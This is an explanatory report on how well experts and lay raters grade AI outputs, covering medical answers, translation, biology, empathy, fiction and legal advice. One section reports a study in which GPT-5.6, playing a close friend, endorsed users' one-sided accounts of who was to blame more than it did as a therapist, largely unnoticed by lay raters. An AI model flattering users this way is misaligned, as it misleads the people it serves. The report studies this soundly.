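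Going back to the source material can reveal such errors. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, a clinician-scientist in training looked for contradictions in the 24 papers and found 13. Reading the full papers, GPT-5 found only one of the 13, but it also found five real contradictions that the human had missed, and it misread or invented two more. If the researchers had treated the human's list as complete, they would have counted all seven extra findings as false alarms. They also found 246 cases where an LLM's long written answer included information that the experts had left out, and the papers supported it in 237 of them. This kind of check works for facts that someone can look up, but not for judging whether the evidence in a paper is strong.

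Planted errors avoid the circularity but have their own weaknesses. A physician who invents errors for a test may think of the kind physicians learn to spot, which would again favour physicians. The original answer may also contain a mistake that nobody planted, and a grader who flags it will be scored as wrong.

Later outcomes can settle some grades too. If a chatbot says a mole is harmless and two graders disagree, a biopsy can show who was right. But doctors don't usually biopsy moles that nobody is worried about, so the moles with a known outcome are not typical. A bad outcome can also follow good advice. Where neither outcomes nor planted errors are available, statistical models can estimate the true grade from many raters' answers. These estimates can also be wrong when the raters share a mistake.

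### Forecasts of a score

Researchers usually score a forecast of a single number by its absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the result. In forecasting the new model's share of correct doses, the physician was off by 18 percentage points and the patient by 3. When there are several forecasts, researchers average the absolute errors.

Rank-order accuracy measures whether the forecasts put the results in the right order. Suppose the physician and the patient forecast the new model's scores on four tests.

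| Test | Result | Physician's forecast | Patient's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | 88% | 68% | 73% |
| Side effects | 80% | 60% | 74% |
| Drug interactions | 72% | 52% | 76% |
| Rare diseases | 60% | 40% | 77% |

The physician is more accurate than the patient by rank correlation but less accurate by mean absolute error. Rank correlation runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one, so the physician, who gets the order exactly right, scores 1, and the patient, who gets it exactly backwards, scores −1. But the physician's guesses are all 20 points too low, which makes the mean absolute error 20 points. The patient's mean absolute error is only 10.5 points, because all the patient's guesses are near the model's true average of 75%.

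Doing well on each measure takes different knowledge. The physician knows which medical topics are hard, and the patient has a better idea of how good new models are. A hospital deciding which kind of answer its pharmacists should double-check would want the physician's forecasts, while a regulator that needs to know whether the model will average above 70% would do better with the patient's. The physician's error is easy to correct, since adding 20 points to each forecast makes them all perfect. Real forecasts are rarely off by a constant amount, and researchers can measure separately how steeply a person's forecasts rise with the results and how much they scatter.

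Rank order is less informative when the results are close together. If the results on four tests are all between 80% and 81%, a handful of questions may determine their order, and a forecaster who ranks them wrongly has made only a small error.

### Forecasts of a probability

For forecasts that give the chance of an event, the usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It counts the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and takes the squared difference from the stated probability. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens (0.3²) and 0.49 if it doesn't (0.7²). The average over all the questions is the forecaster's Brier score, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's original formula also adds the squared error for the event not happening, which doubles every figure, so readers need to know which version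 a study used.)

Squaring the error rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming to be certain. Absolute error would instead reward exaggeration, because the expected error would be 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

The Brier score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

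Suppose the physician and the patient each estimate the chance that the new model will score above 90% on each of 20 tests, and it does so on ten. The physician gives ten tests a 100% chance and the other ten a 0% chance. The model succeeds on seven of the first ten and three of the second. The patient groups the tests differently, giving ten a 60% chance and the other ten a 40% chance. The model succeeds on six of the patient's first ten and four of the second.

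The calibration term measures how far the stated probabilities are from what happened. The physician's 100% forecasts came true 70% of the time, a squared difference of 0.09. The 0% forecasts came true 30% of the time, which is also 0.09, so the average is 0.09. The patient's forecasts came true exactly as often as stated, so the term is 0. (Statisticians often call this term "reliability", though it has nothing to do with agreement between graders.)

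Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. Overall, the model succeeded on 50% of the tests. The physician's two groups had success rates of 70% and 30%, each 20 points from the overall rate, which gives a resolution of 0.2² = 0.04. The patient's groups were only 10 points away, which gives 0.1² = 0.01. Uncertainty is the overall rate multiplied by one minus that rate, or 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It depends only on the questions, so it is the same for both forecasters.

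| Forecaster | Calibration (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Patient | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The physician was better than the patient at telling which tests the model would do well on, but was overconfident and so scored worse than both the patient and someone who said 50% every time. If the physician had forecast 70% and 30% for the same two groups of tests, the score would have been 0.21, better than the patient's. An expert who loses on the Brier score may therefore know more about the subject but need practice in stating probabilities.

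The uncertainty term makes it risky to compare Brier scores from different sets of questions. If only 5% of the events in a set happen, a person who says 5% every time will score 0.0475 without knowing anything about the individual questions. That looks far better than the 0.21 the physician would have scored. Experts and lay people need to answer the same questions, preferably at the same time, before their scores can show who forecasts better.

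Forecasters need to answer many questions before their calibration can be judged. A forecaster whose 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time in the long run will still get seven or fewer out of ten right about 7% of the time, and would then look overconfident.

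## Grading answers that can be shown to be right or wrong

To grade an answer, a rater has to read it, notice any errors, judge how serious they are and choose a score. Each step calls for different knowledge, and lay raters fail at some steps more than others.

In an example from Shekar and colleagues, a patient asked a telemedicine website whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). A doctor on the site answered no. The air has usually leaked from a collapsed lung, and doctors treat it by putting a drainage tube between the ribs. The answer from GPT-3, an LLM released in 2020, was that the surgery might improve the condition but was not guaranteed to.

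Almost anyone can read GPT-3's answer, but to notice the error, a grader has to know that lung reduction surgery treats a different condition, a chronic lung disease also called emphysema. To judge how serious the error is, the grader also has to know that a collapsed lung can be an emergency, so waiting for a planned operation could be dangerous. Only then can the grader turn "wrong and possibly dangerous" into a score, perhaps 1 out of 5. A lay grader who doesn't notice the error can't judge its seriousness, and may even give credit for the cautious wording.

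### Reading the answer and noticing an error

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) includes an experiment in which 96 lay people each rated ten of 90 answers to patients' questions. Doctors had written 30 of the answers and GPT-3 the other 60. A panel of four physicians had classed half of GPT-3's answers as high accuracy and half as low accuracy. The figures here come from the preprint.

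| Answers | Lay raters' understanding (1 to 5) | Share of ratings calling the answer valid | Willingness to follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' | 3.97 | 81% | 3.68 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 4.58 | 95% | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 4.48 | 87% | 3.85 |

The lay raters said they had no trouble understanding GPT-3's answers and found them easier to understand than the doctors'. If "valid" is the right verdict on a high-accuracy answer and the wrong one on a low-accuracy answer, the lay raters accepted 95% of the good answers but caught only 13% of the bad ones. They were also about as willing to follow the bad advice as the good, since the differences in the last column were not statistically significant.

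There are three reasons to be careful with the 13%. First, a low-accuracy answer was not always wrong. Under the points rule, an answer that three physicians called "maybe" accurate and one called accurate scored 9 out of 12, which put it in the low group even though none of them had called it wrong. A lay person who called that answer valid hadn't clearly made a mistake.

The preprint also gives no catch rate for individual physicians. The lay raters caught 13% of the answers that the panel put in the low group, which would look less bad if a typical physician working alone would have caught 40% rather than 90%.

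Finally, the physicians' own grades may have depended on whether they knew the source. Three of the four physicians who had set the reference grades also rated the doctors' answers. They knew which answers came from AI, and rated those as significantly less accurate. Six other physicians rated both kinds without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the gap may come from differences between the two groups of physicians. But if knowing the source lowered the grades, some of GPT-3's answers ended up in the low group partly for that reason. The lay raters' judgment of whether GPT-3's answers were as good as the doctors' was closer to that of the physicians who didn't know the source than to that of the physicians who did.

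Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the errors. They found that LLMs were much worse than medical experts at detecting these errors and no better than lay people, so the experts were probably much better than the lay people.

Lay raters may also not realise when they lack the knowledge to judge an answer. In another of Shekar and colleagues' experiments, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, yet their average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Guessing who wrote an answer is a different task from spotting an error in it, but the result suggests that testers can't identify doubtful grades by asking lay raters how confident they are. Physicians seem to have some sense of their limits. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response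 Clinical Questions* let its ten physicians abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and they abstained more often on questions they considered harder.

### Whether effort can replace knowledge

Lay graders can look up what they don't know. The best-known test of how much this helps is *GPQA* (2023), by Rein and colleagues, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour on the average question. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

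GPQA's validators answered questions, while a grader is given an answer to check. Without an answer key, though, a grader who sees only the choice "C" has to determine whether C is right, which is most of the work of answering the question. An answer that includes its reasoning is easier to check because the grader can look for a faulty step.

The 31-point gap between experts and non-experts is also partly due to how Rein and colleagues built the test. They wanted questions that a web search wouldn't solve, and paid writers bonuses for questions that experts got right and non-experts got wrong. Many facts that graders need are much easier to find. A lay person can look up the maximum dose of paracetamol in a minute if they think to check it, but the patient who gave the headache answer a 5 had no reason to suspect the dose.

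Non-experts can get better help online now than they could in 2023. The best model that Rein and colleagues tested, GPT-4, scored 39%, not much better than the non-experts. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored people with doctorates on GPQA's hardest questions, and anyone with web access can now consult models at least as strong. A non-expert who did so would probably score higher than the non-experts in the original study. But the grade would measure the LLM's knowledge, and it would be a poor check on another LLM that makes the same mistakes.

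### Judging how much an error matters

A grader can find every error in an answer and still give the wrong grade by misjudging how serious the errors are. Suppose an AI drafts a letter for a tenant appealing an eviction, and the letter misspells the judge's name and gives the deadline for appealing as 30 days instead of 21. A careful lay reader might look up both facts and mark the letter down for two small mistakes. A lawyer would know that the misspelling is embarrassing but that the tenant could lose their home because of the wrong deadline.

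Code is unusual because a lay person can run it. If a program that is supposed to sort a list of customers crashes, a lay person can see that it has failed. But a program might sort the list perfectly and also store the customers' passwords where any visitor to the website can read them. A lay tester would probably not notice this and, if someone pointed it out, might still treat it as a small fault in a program that otherwise works.

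Many competitions used to rank translation systems by asking crowdworkers for one overall score per translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues (2021) instead had professional translators mark each error, and its severity, in the output of leading systems from WMT, a yearly machine translation competition. A fixed rule then turned the marks into a score, with a penalty of 1 point for most minor errors, 5 for most major errors, and 25 for text too garbled to count as a translation.

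If one translation of a drug leaflet has four awkward phrases, and another reads smoothly but leaves out the "not" in "do not take with alcohol", the first loses 4 points and the second loses 5 under Freitag and colleagues' rule. A crowdworker giving an overall score could easily prefer the second, especially if they didn't compare it closely with the original. The translators grading these had to notice the missing word and call it a major error, but the rule set how much it counted relative to an awkward phrase.

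The professionals' ranking of the systems differed substantially from the crowdworkers'. The professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones, and some automatic metrics came closer to the professionals' judgements than the crowdworkers did. However, the professionals also used a different method. They marked errors one at a time, which makes anyone read more carefully, so we can't attribute the whole difference to expertise.

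WMT's organisers have since used professional error marking to test automatic metrics. Machine translation has also improved, so lay raters would probably do worse now than in 2021. As clumsy sentences become rarer, a larger share of the remaining errors can be found only by comparing the translation with the original.

### RAND's non-expert graders

In their RAND report on autograders (LLM judges that score each answer), Dev and colleagues measured complete grades instead of single steps. They tested autograders on four kinds of material that experts had already graded, and recruited non-experts to grade two of them. The errors below are normalised, so 0 means a perfect match with the experts' grades and 0.1 means grades were off by a tenth of the scale on average.

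| Material | Who set the reference grades | Non-expert graders | Non-experts' error | GPT-4.1's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School pupils' essays | Two or three experienced graders per essay | 3 administrative assistants | 0.159 | 0.134 |
| Biology answers from an LLM | Three biologists with doctorates | 3 research assistants | 0.187 | 0.120 |
| AI agents' attempts to order DNA | One of three biologists with doctorates | None | – | 0.038 |
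| LLMs' responses to harmful requests | Three people per response | None | – | 0.098 |

The essays provide little evidence about grading AI, because pupils aged roughly 11 to 18 wrote them. The evidence about lay people grading AI outputs therefore comes from three research assistants who had taken no more than an introductory college course in biology. Each graded the same 48 biology answers, all from Mistral-7B, a small LLM whose mistakes may not resemble those of today's leading models.

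Each biology question came with a list of one to 22 points that a good answer should contain. Biologists had written the lists and decided how much each point counted, so the assistants only had to mark each point as present or absent, though an answer might express it in unfamiliar words. Their scores were still off by 0.187, or nearly two points on a question with ten.

The report doesn't show how much of this error comes from the graders being lay people. The reference grade was the average of the three biologists' grades, and Dev and colleagues don't say how far a single biologist was from that average. The research assistants were nearly as good as an expert if one biologist typically differed from the average by 0.15, but far worse if the typical difference was 0.05. The essay results lack the same information. The administrative assistants were off by about 0.8 of a point on a scale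 from 1 to 6, assuming the researchers divided each error by the length of the scale, and two experienced essay graders may also differ by that much.

The study does compare lay people with LLM judges, but on biology the result is uncertain. GPT-4.1's error was about 5 percentage points lower than the research assistants' in a simple comparison. The difference fell to 1.5 points and was no longer significant when the researchers controlled for who had done the grading. They calculated that a study of this size could reliably detect only differences of at least 8 points. Another LLM, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was clearly worse than the research assistants, with an error of 0.263 on the biology answers when given the same rubric.

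GPT-4.1's lead on the essays was significant, at about 3 points. All five LLMs that RAND tested with the plain rubric had lower errors than the administrative assistants, even though the assistants had done a short training exercise, scoring sample essays and then seeing the correct scores. But the report gives inconsistent figures for the assistants' error, 0.159 in the full results and 0.132 in the regression.

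It is also unclear whether the non-experts worked unaided. According to the main text, the instructions discouraged them from using outside resources such as web searches. According to an appendix, they were neither encouraged to use nor discouraged from using the internet or AI tools. If a research assistant asked a chatbot whether an answer about bacteria was correct, the error of 0.187 would partly reflect the chatbot's accuracy.

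Dev and colleagues recommend using LLM judges to replace or supplement non-expert graders in large evaluations. The essay results give this some support, but the biology results mainly show that GPT-4.1 was unlikely to be much worse than three particular people. The researchers call the human comparison a small, preliminary pilot and ask for larger samples. Their graders may also have been better than the crowdworkers testers usually hire. The graders were employees of a research organisation, working at a rate of $60 an hour, and those who graded biology all had at least an undergraduate degree.

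### When experts disagree about facts

Two studies of AI answers found that knowledgeable graders often disagree about which answers are accurate. They should mostly agree if knowledge is what lets a grader see errors.

The lower figures come from *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (Mohsin, 2025). Five LLMs answered ten questions about each of 21 sections from the annual reports of large US technology companies. Five annotators, whom the paper describes as experts, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on factual accuracy and four other qualities. Their agreement on factual accuracy was close to chance, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from −0.050 for Gemini's answers to 0.101 for GPT-4's.

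In *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026), three medical professionals graded 59 answers from a chatbot for pregnant women in India. Their agreement on correctness averaged a weighted kappa of 0.45, with individual pairs ranging from 0.34 to 0.70. That average is far above chance but well below the 0.8 that computational linguists usually look for.

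Such figures could mean that the experts made mistakes, that they interpreted the scale differently, or that the answers were too similar to tell apart. The last of these is easy to overlook, because it can make careful graders look careless. Suppose each grader's scores miss an answer's true quality by a typical 0.6 points. The intraclass correlation is the variance between answers divided by that variance plus the variance of the graders' errors. If the answers range widely, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, it comes to

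1.2² ÷ (1.2² + 0.6²) = 0.80

If the answers are all about equally good, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, it comes to

0.2² ÷ (0.2² + 0.6²) = 0.10

The graders are exactly as accurate in both cases.

Lack of variation probably explains part of the result in finance. The five LLMs' average scores for factual accuracy all fell between about 3.8 and 4.2. The annotators also may not have scored each answer separately. Mohsin reports that each annotator scored 210 answers per LLM, but 122 of the 125 averages in the paper's table match, to two decimal places, an average of 21 whole-number scores. So many matches would be very unlikely if each average came from 210 scores. The most likely explanation is that the annotators gave each LLM one score per company report, covering all ten answers. A serious error in one answer would then have less effect on the score if the other nine were sound,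 and most scores would be near 4.

The questions were also a poor test of agreement about facts. One asked which business strategy suited the company best, and another asked how clearly the company explained its business model, on a scale of 1 to 5. Annotators can check whether an answer misquotes the report, but they can't check whether a company's explanation deserves a 3 or a 4. Averaged over the five LLMs, alpha was about 0.04 for factual accuracy, barely higher than for conciseness (0.03). This suggests that the annotators didn't all interpret "factual accuracy" the same way. Careless grading could also explain the low agreement, and the paper's data can't rule it out.

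The maternal-health answers also varied little in quality, because most were good. On a scale from 1 (best) to 3, the average correctness score was 1.32. An expert's score differed from the average of the other experts' scores by only 0.27 points, and 78% of scores were within half a point. So a kappa of 0.45 makes the disagreements look larger than they were, since many must have been between a 1 and a 2. The estimates are also rough, because one pair of experts had only 18 answers in common.

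But some of that disagreement was probably real disagreement about how much an error mattered. Only two of the 59 answers had an average correctness score of 2.5 or worse. In one, the chatbot treated slow growth of the fetus as possibly normal without stressing that a doctor should check it. In the other, it gave reassurance that was right only at a certain stage of pregnancy, and the user hadn't said what stage they were at. Neither answer necessarily contained a false sentence. Whether such an answer counts as incorrect depends on how much a grader expects a chatbot to ask or warn when the question leaves something out. Jha and colleagues report that the experts saw neither answer as a safety problem.

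Whether a grader marks medical advice as correct can also depend on where they trained. An early version of Jha and colleagues' LLM judge agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time, partly because it marked advice that followed Indian guidelines as wrong. Physicians trained in different countries could disagree for the same reason, even when each correctly applies their own country's guidelines.

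The German physicians' average kappa of 0.612 was higher than in the maternal-health study, although they had no discussion or joint practice beforehand. Their working conditions made agreement easier. They had a definition of "incorrect" that covered factual errors, missing information that a complete answer needed, and answers too vague to judge. They could also see the flashcard's answer, and the five LLMs differed widely in accuracy, from 17.8% to 66.0%.

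The same physicians also rated each question as easy, medium or hard, with an alpha of only 0.208. Alpha and kappa aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is large, and the people and questions were the same. The physicians knew enough medicine to agree fairly well on whether an answer was right, but they had no shared standard for "hard", which might mean hard for a student, a specialist or themselves. This is the best evidence among these studies that a vague scale can produce disagreement even among raters who know the subject.

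Some disagreement between experts is still due to error. Cecil and Freedman's annotators each missed most of the faulty sections, and people who overlook different errors will disagree even if they share a standard. To separate error from the other explanations, researchers could show disagreeing experts each other's reasons. A physician's reply would then show whether they had missed a problem or had noticed it and decided it didn't matter.

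Similar answers and vague scales also hide differences between experts and lay people. Nearly all the financial answers scored around 4, so a lay grader who gave every answer a 4 could have seemed as accurate as the experts. A fair comparison needs a good number of answers that are definitely wrong, including some that don't look wrong to a lay reader.

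## Grading qualities that have no single right answer

A patient who overlooks a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer has made a grading mistake, even if they liked the answer. Mistakes are harder to define when the output is a comforting message or a short story. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their sister forgot their birthday again because she only cares about herself. The chatbot replies that this must hurt and that the sister is clearly selfish. The user gives the reply a 5, but a counsellor gives it a 2 because the chatbot treated one side of a family quarrel as fact.

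The counsellor's grade is accurate if the reference is the profession's standard, and the user's grade is accurate if the reference is what the user likes. A researcher could also use whether the user benefited as the reference, perhaps by checking a month later how the user feels and whether the sisters are still talking. Neither grader could be sure of that result when grading.

| Output | Profession's standard | User's benefit | User's preference |
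|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Comforts the person without taking their account as fact | The person copes better afterwards | The message felt kind |
| Answer to a law student | Applies the right rule and weighs both sides | The student can analyse the next case | The explanation was easy to follow |
| Short story | Has a distinct voice and avoids cliché | Hard to separate from enjoyment | The reader enjoyed it |
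| Report for a client | Meets the norms of the occupation | The client makes a better decision | The client likes how it reads and looks |

Studies comparing experts with lay people on such outputs have mostly measured standards or preferences, since benefits take longer to show.

### Comforting people and agreeing with them

*What Users Cannot See* studies replies that an LLM, GPT-5.6, wrote to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post three times, once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The paper scores the replies on soothing (comforting the person), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the person's view of what happened and who is to blame). The reply about the sister soothes and endorses but doesn't reframe.

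Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme scored 60 of the replies. Ninety-four American adults recruited online scored the same 60 and 30 others, with about three people rating each reply.

| Behaviour | Agreement between the two experts (weighted kappa) | Agreement between lay raters (intraclass correlation) | Lay average against expert average (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
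| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

The expert and lay agreement figures are not directly comparable because they are different statistics, calculated on different sets of replies. Each lay rater also saw only three replies, all to the same post, while the experts scored all 60 and had time to learn to use the scale consistently. The experts were probably more consistent than the lay raters, but we can't tell from the table by how much.

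The last column uses the same statistic as the first, on the same 60 replies. On soothing and reframing, the lay average agreed less with the experts' average than the two experts agreed with each other. On endorsing, it agreed about as well. But averages tend to agree better than individuals do, so the endorsing result doesn't show that a single lay rater was as good as an expert. The experts' figure for endorsing is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

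The main concern raised in the study is that lay people often fail to notice endorsement. In the 30 cases where both experts marked an endorsing behaviour as present, a majority of the lay raters saw it in only 18 (60%). The figure for soothing was higher, at 86%, but lay raters also reported soothing in 41% of the cases where both experts said there was none, compared with 14% for endorsing.

| Behaviour | Lay majority saw it when both experts did | Lay majority saw it when neither expert did | Difference |
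|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 41% | 45 points |
| Reframing | 67% | 20% | 47 points |
| Endorsing | 60% | 14% | 46 points |

The differences are almost identical, so the lay majority could tell endorsing from its absence about as well as it could for the other two behaviours, but it needed stronger evidence before calling something endorsement. The very low agreement between individual lay raters is better evidence that they found endorsing especially hard to judge, though the experts did too. The experts' rate of missed cases is unknown, because a case only counted if both experts had identified it.

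In the role of a friend, GPT-5.6 endorsed more and reframed less than it did as a therapist, but the lay raters found the two roles about equally helpful (2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist, on a scale from 0 to 4). A developer who collected only ratings of overall helpfulness would have missed this difference in the replies.

The importance of the difference depends on how endorsement affects people, which the study didn't measure. Agreeing with someone can be the right response if they have been treated unfairly. The lay raters were also reading replies to strangers' problems, so their ratings may not match the preferences of the people who wrote the posts.

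### Whether someone felt understood

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* used 200 text conversations in which one side described a personal problem and the other tried to be supportive. People wrote most of the supportive messages, so the results apply to AI outputs only indirectly. The researchers took 21 questions from four frameworks for judging empathy and collected 3,150 ratings from three experts and 2,844 from crowdworkers.

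The median weighted kappa between experts was 0.58. Between the crowd's ratings and the experts' median rating, it was 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but 0.33 is the median of the 21 values it lists.) The crowd did much worse on some questions than on others:

| What raters judged | Typical pair of experts | Crowd against experts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the reply expressed warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.70 |
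| Whether it explored the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| How much practical advice it gave | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Whether it would make the person feel validated | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Whether it dismissed the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Crowdworkers recognised warmth without help. The low figure for practical advice is odd, because nobody needs training in communication to see whether a message contains advice. Some crowdworkers may have been careless or used the scale differently. If so, lack of expertise doesn't fully explain the gap on the other questions either.

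Crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as everybody's. One crowdworker agreed, but another thought the reply validated the person's emotions. In one of the four sets of conversations, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the conversations that were dismissive by the experts' median rating. No two experts disagreed in that way. The researchers suspect that crowdworkers gave supporters credit for meaning well.

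Several of the questions asked how a reply would make the person with the problem feel. The best reference for that is the person's own report, which the researchers had for some conversations. On six questions, the crowd's ratings agreed with these reports more than the experts' did (median kappa 0.33 versus 0.11). The experts agreed fairly well with one another about who would feel understood, but very little with those people themselves.

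The researchers warn that politeness could have produced this result. People who receive support may rate it generously, and crowdworkers may do the same, which would raise the weighted kappa between them. An expert who ranked the replies in the same order as the recipients, but scored each one two points lower, would still have a low kappa. Comparing the rank orders would help show whether the crowd understood the recipients better than the experts did or was just as polite as the recipients. Even the crowd's kappa of 0.33 is low, so neither group was good at guessing how someone else felt.

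### Professional advice and LLM judges

Professionals grading advice on diet or mental health judge whether it suits the person asking, as well as whether its facts are right. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), Szymanski and colleagues gave ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists 25 questions each from their own field. For each question, the professionals chose the better of two answers, one from GPT-4o and one from the older GPT-3.5. Ten lay people per field compared the same pairs of answers, as did GPT-4 acting as an LLM judge.

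| Group | Agreement with GPT-4 | Agreement when GPT-4 was told to act as an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 64% | 68% |
| Psychologists | 60% | 64% |
| Lay people, in each field | 80% | 76% |

Choosing at random would give 50%. The judge's preferences were therefore closer to those of lay people, and Szymanski and colleagues suggest that this is because developers mostly train LLMs on lay people's preferences. Telling the judge to act as an expert moved its preferences slightly towards those of the professionals.

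The gap may be less certain than the paper implies. All the percentages are multiples of four, which would fit a sample of 25 questions, and the gap would then be only two to five questions. A sample that small could not produce the reported p-value of below 0.0001, so the test presumably counted all ten people's choices on each question as separate evidence, although they were reading the same two answers.

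The table also doesn't show how often lay people agreed with the professionals, and each group's agreement with an LLM judge is a poor substitute for that comparison. If GPT-4 matched the dietitians on 16 of 25 questions and the lay people on 20, the two groups could have agreed with each other on as few as 11 questions or as many as 21.

The reasons the professionals gave are more informative. One dietitian rejected an answer for a misleading claim about carbohydrates, an error a lay person could have found by looking it up. But a psychologist preferred a short answer partly because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and too much information might worry them. GPT-4 tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer. The psychologist was predicting how an answer would affect a patient, based on experience with patients that most lay raters don't have. So an expert's preference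 can partly be a forecast of how much an answer will help the user, and that forecast could be checked.

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. They had 11 LLMs repeat judgements that people had already made in 20 datasets. Where people had graded on a scale, the scores from all 11 models correlated better with those of non-experts than with those of experts. They suggest that non-experts and LLMs may both rely on surface features while experts apply stricter criteria, but they call this speculative.

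Another possibility is that the experts had harder material to grade. In the paper's illustration, an expert grades translations while non-experts rate whether a reply fits a conversation. The choice of dataset can matter a lot. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores for English-to-German translation was 0.63 on 2020 data and 0.22 on 2023 data. One collection of safety judgements about chatbot conversations has both expert and crowdsourced labels, and the leading models matched both about equally poorly. The labels were yes-or-no rather than grades on a scale, so they don't contradict the main result, but they are a fairer test of expertise.

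### Readers of fiction

The profession's standard has its weakest claim to override the user's in fiction, because most people read stories for pleasure. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 readers from leading creative writing programmes with 516 college-educated general readers. The 28 had completed or were taking a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), usually the highest degree in the field. Both groups read pairs of excerpts of up to 450 words, in which a person and an LLM had each imitated the same well-known author. They chose which was better written and, in separate comparisons that included a passage by the real author, which was closer to that author's style.

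Some of the AI excerpts came from ordinary LLMs prompted with instructions and samples of the author's work. Others came from versions of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further (fine-tuned) on one author's complete works.

| AI excerpt | Question | MFA readers choosing AI | General readers choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted | Better written | 27% | 57% |
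| Fine-tuned | Closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned | Better written | 58% | 70% |

The paper states these results mainly as odds ratios, which look more dramatic. For the writing quality of prompted excerpts, the MFA readers' odds ratio was 0.13, which the paper describes as roughly an eightfold preference for the human writer. But this ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, the first odds are p ÷ (1 − p) and the second are the same fraction upside down, so the ratio is

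odds ratio = (p ÷ (1 − p))²

Setting this to 0.13 gives a p of about 27%, so the MFA readers chose the human excerpt a little under three times as often as the AI one. The table's figures for prompted excerpts come from this formula, which also reproduces the paper's percentages for the fine-tuned excerpts.

The MFA readers also agreed with each other much more than general readers did. For the quality of prompted excerpts, their kappa was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for general readers. With fine-tuned excerpts it rose to 0.67. They tended to pick the same excerpt in each pair, which suggests a shared standard for good prose. A shared preference for human or AI writing alone wouldn't explain this agreement, because they chose the AI excerpt only 58% of the time.

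Part of that standard seems to be a dislike of typical AI writing. MFA readers were less likely to choose a prompted excerpt if AI-detection software gave it a high score, and clichés explained some of this effect. General readers hardly minded such writing. It would be strange to call them inaccurate for that, since enjoying a familiar phrase is not an error. Whether a passage resembles an author's style is closer to a matter of fact, so a general reader could like a passage and still misjudge the resemblance.

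The MFA readers may have preferred the human excerpts partly because people with very similar training wrote them. The same 28 people wrote and judged these excerpts, although nobody judged their own work. They may also have read more carefully than the general readers, because they earned $75 for ten judgements of quality while general readers earned about $15 an hour. But when fine-tuning removed the AI excerpts' usual mannerisms, the experts preferred those excerpts too.

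### What agreement between professionals can show

Two large studies of professional work had no lay graders. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 American professors of contract law answered questions that students might bring to office hours. They then compared colleagues' answers with those of two LLM systems, without knowing who had written which, and chose the one they would rather give a student. They chose the LLM's answer about 75% of the time, and flagged 12% of the professors' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 3.5% of the LLMs'.

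Many of the questions had no single correct answer, but Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors still applied a "latent professional standard", an unwritten, shared sense of what makes an answer good. Their evidence is that professors who saw the same pair of answers tended to make the same choice. Some of this agreement would occur anyway, because the professors all tended to prefer the LLMs' answers. Two professors who each picked the LLM's answer at random 75% of the time would agree on 62.5% of pairs (0.75² + 0.25²).

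Actual agreement was about 77% on policy questions, 68% on questions about particular cases or statutes, and 65% on legal doctrine and hypothetical cases. Salinas and colleagues calculated the minimum separately for each question and consider the margin above it substantial. The rougher calculation here gives a clear margin for policy questions and a small one for the others. Surprisingly, agreement was highest on policy questions, which are among the least likely to have a right answer.

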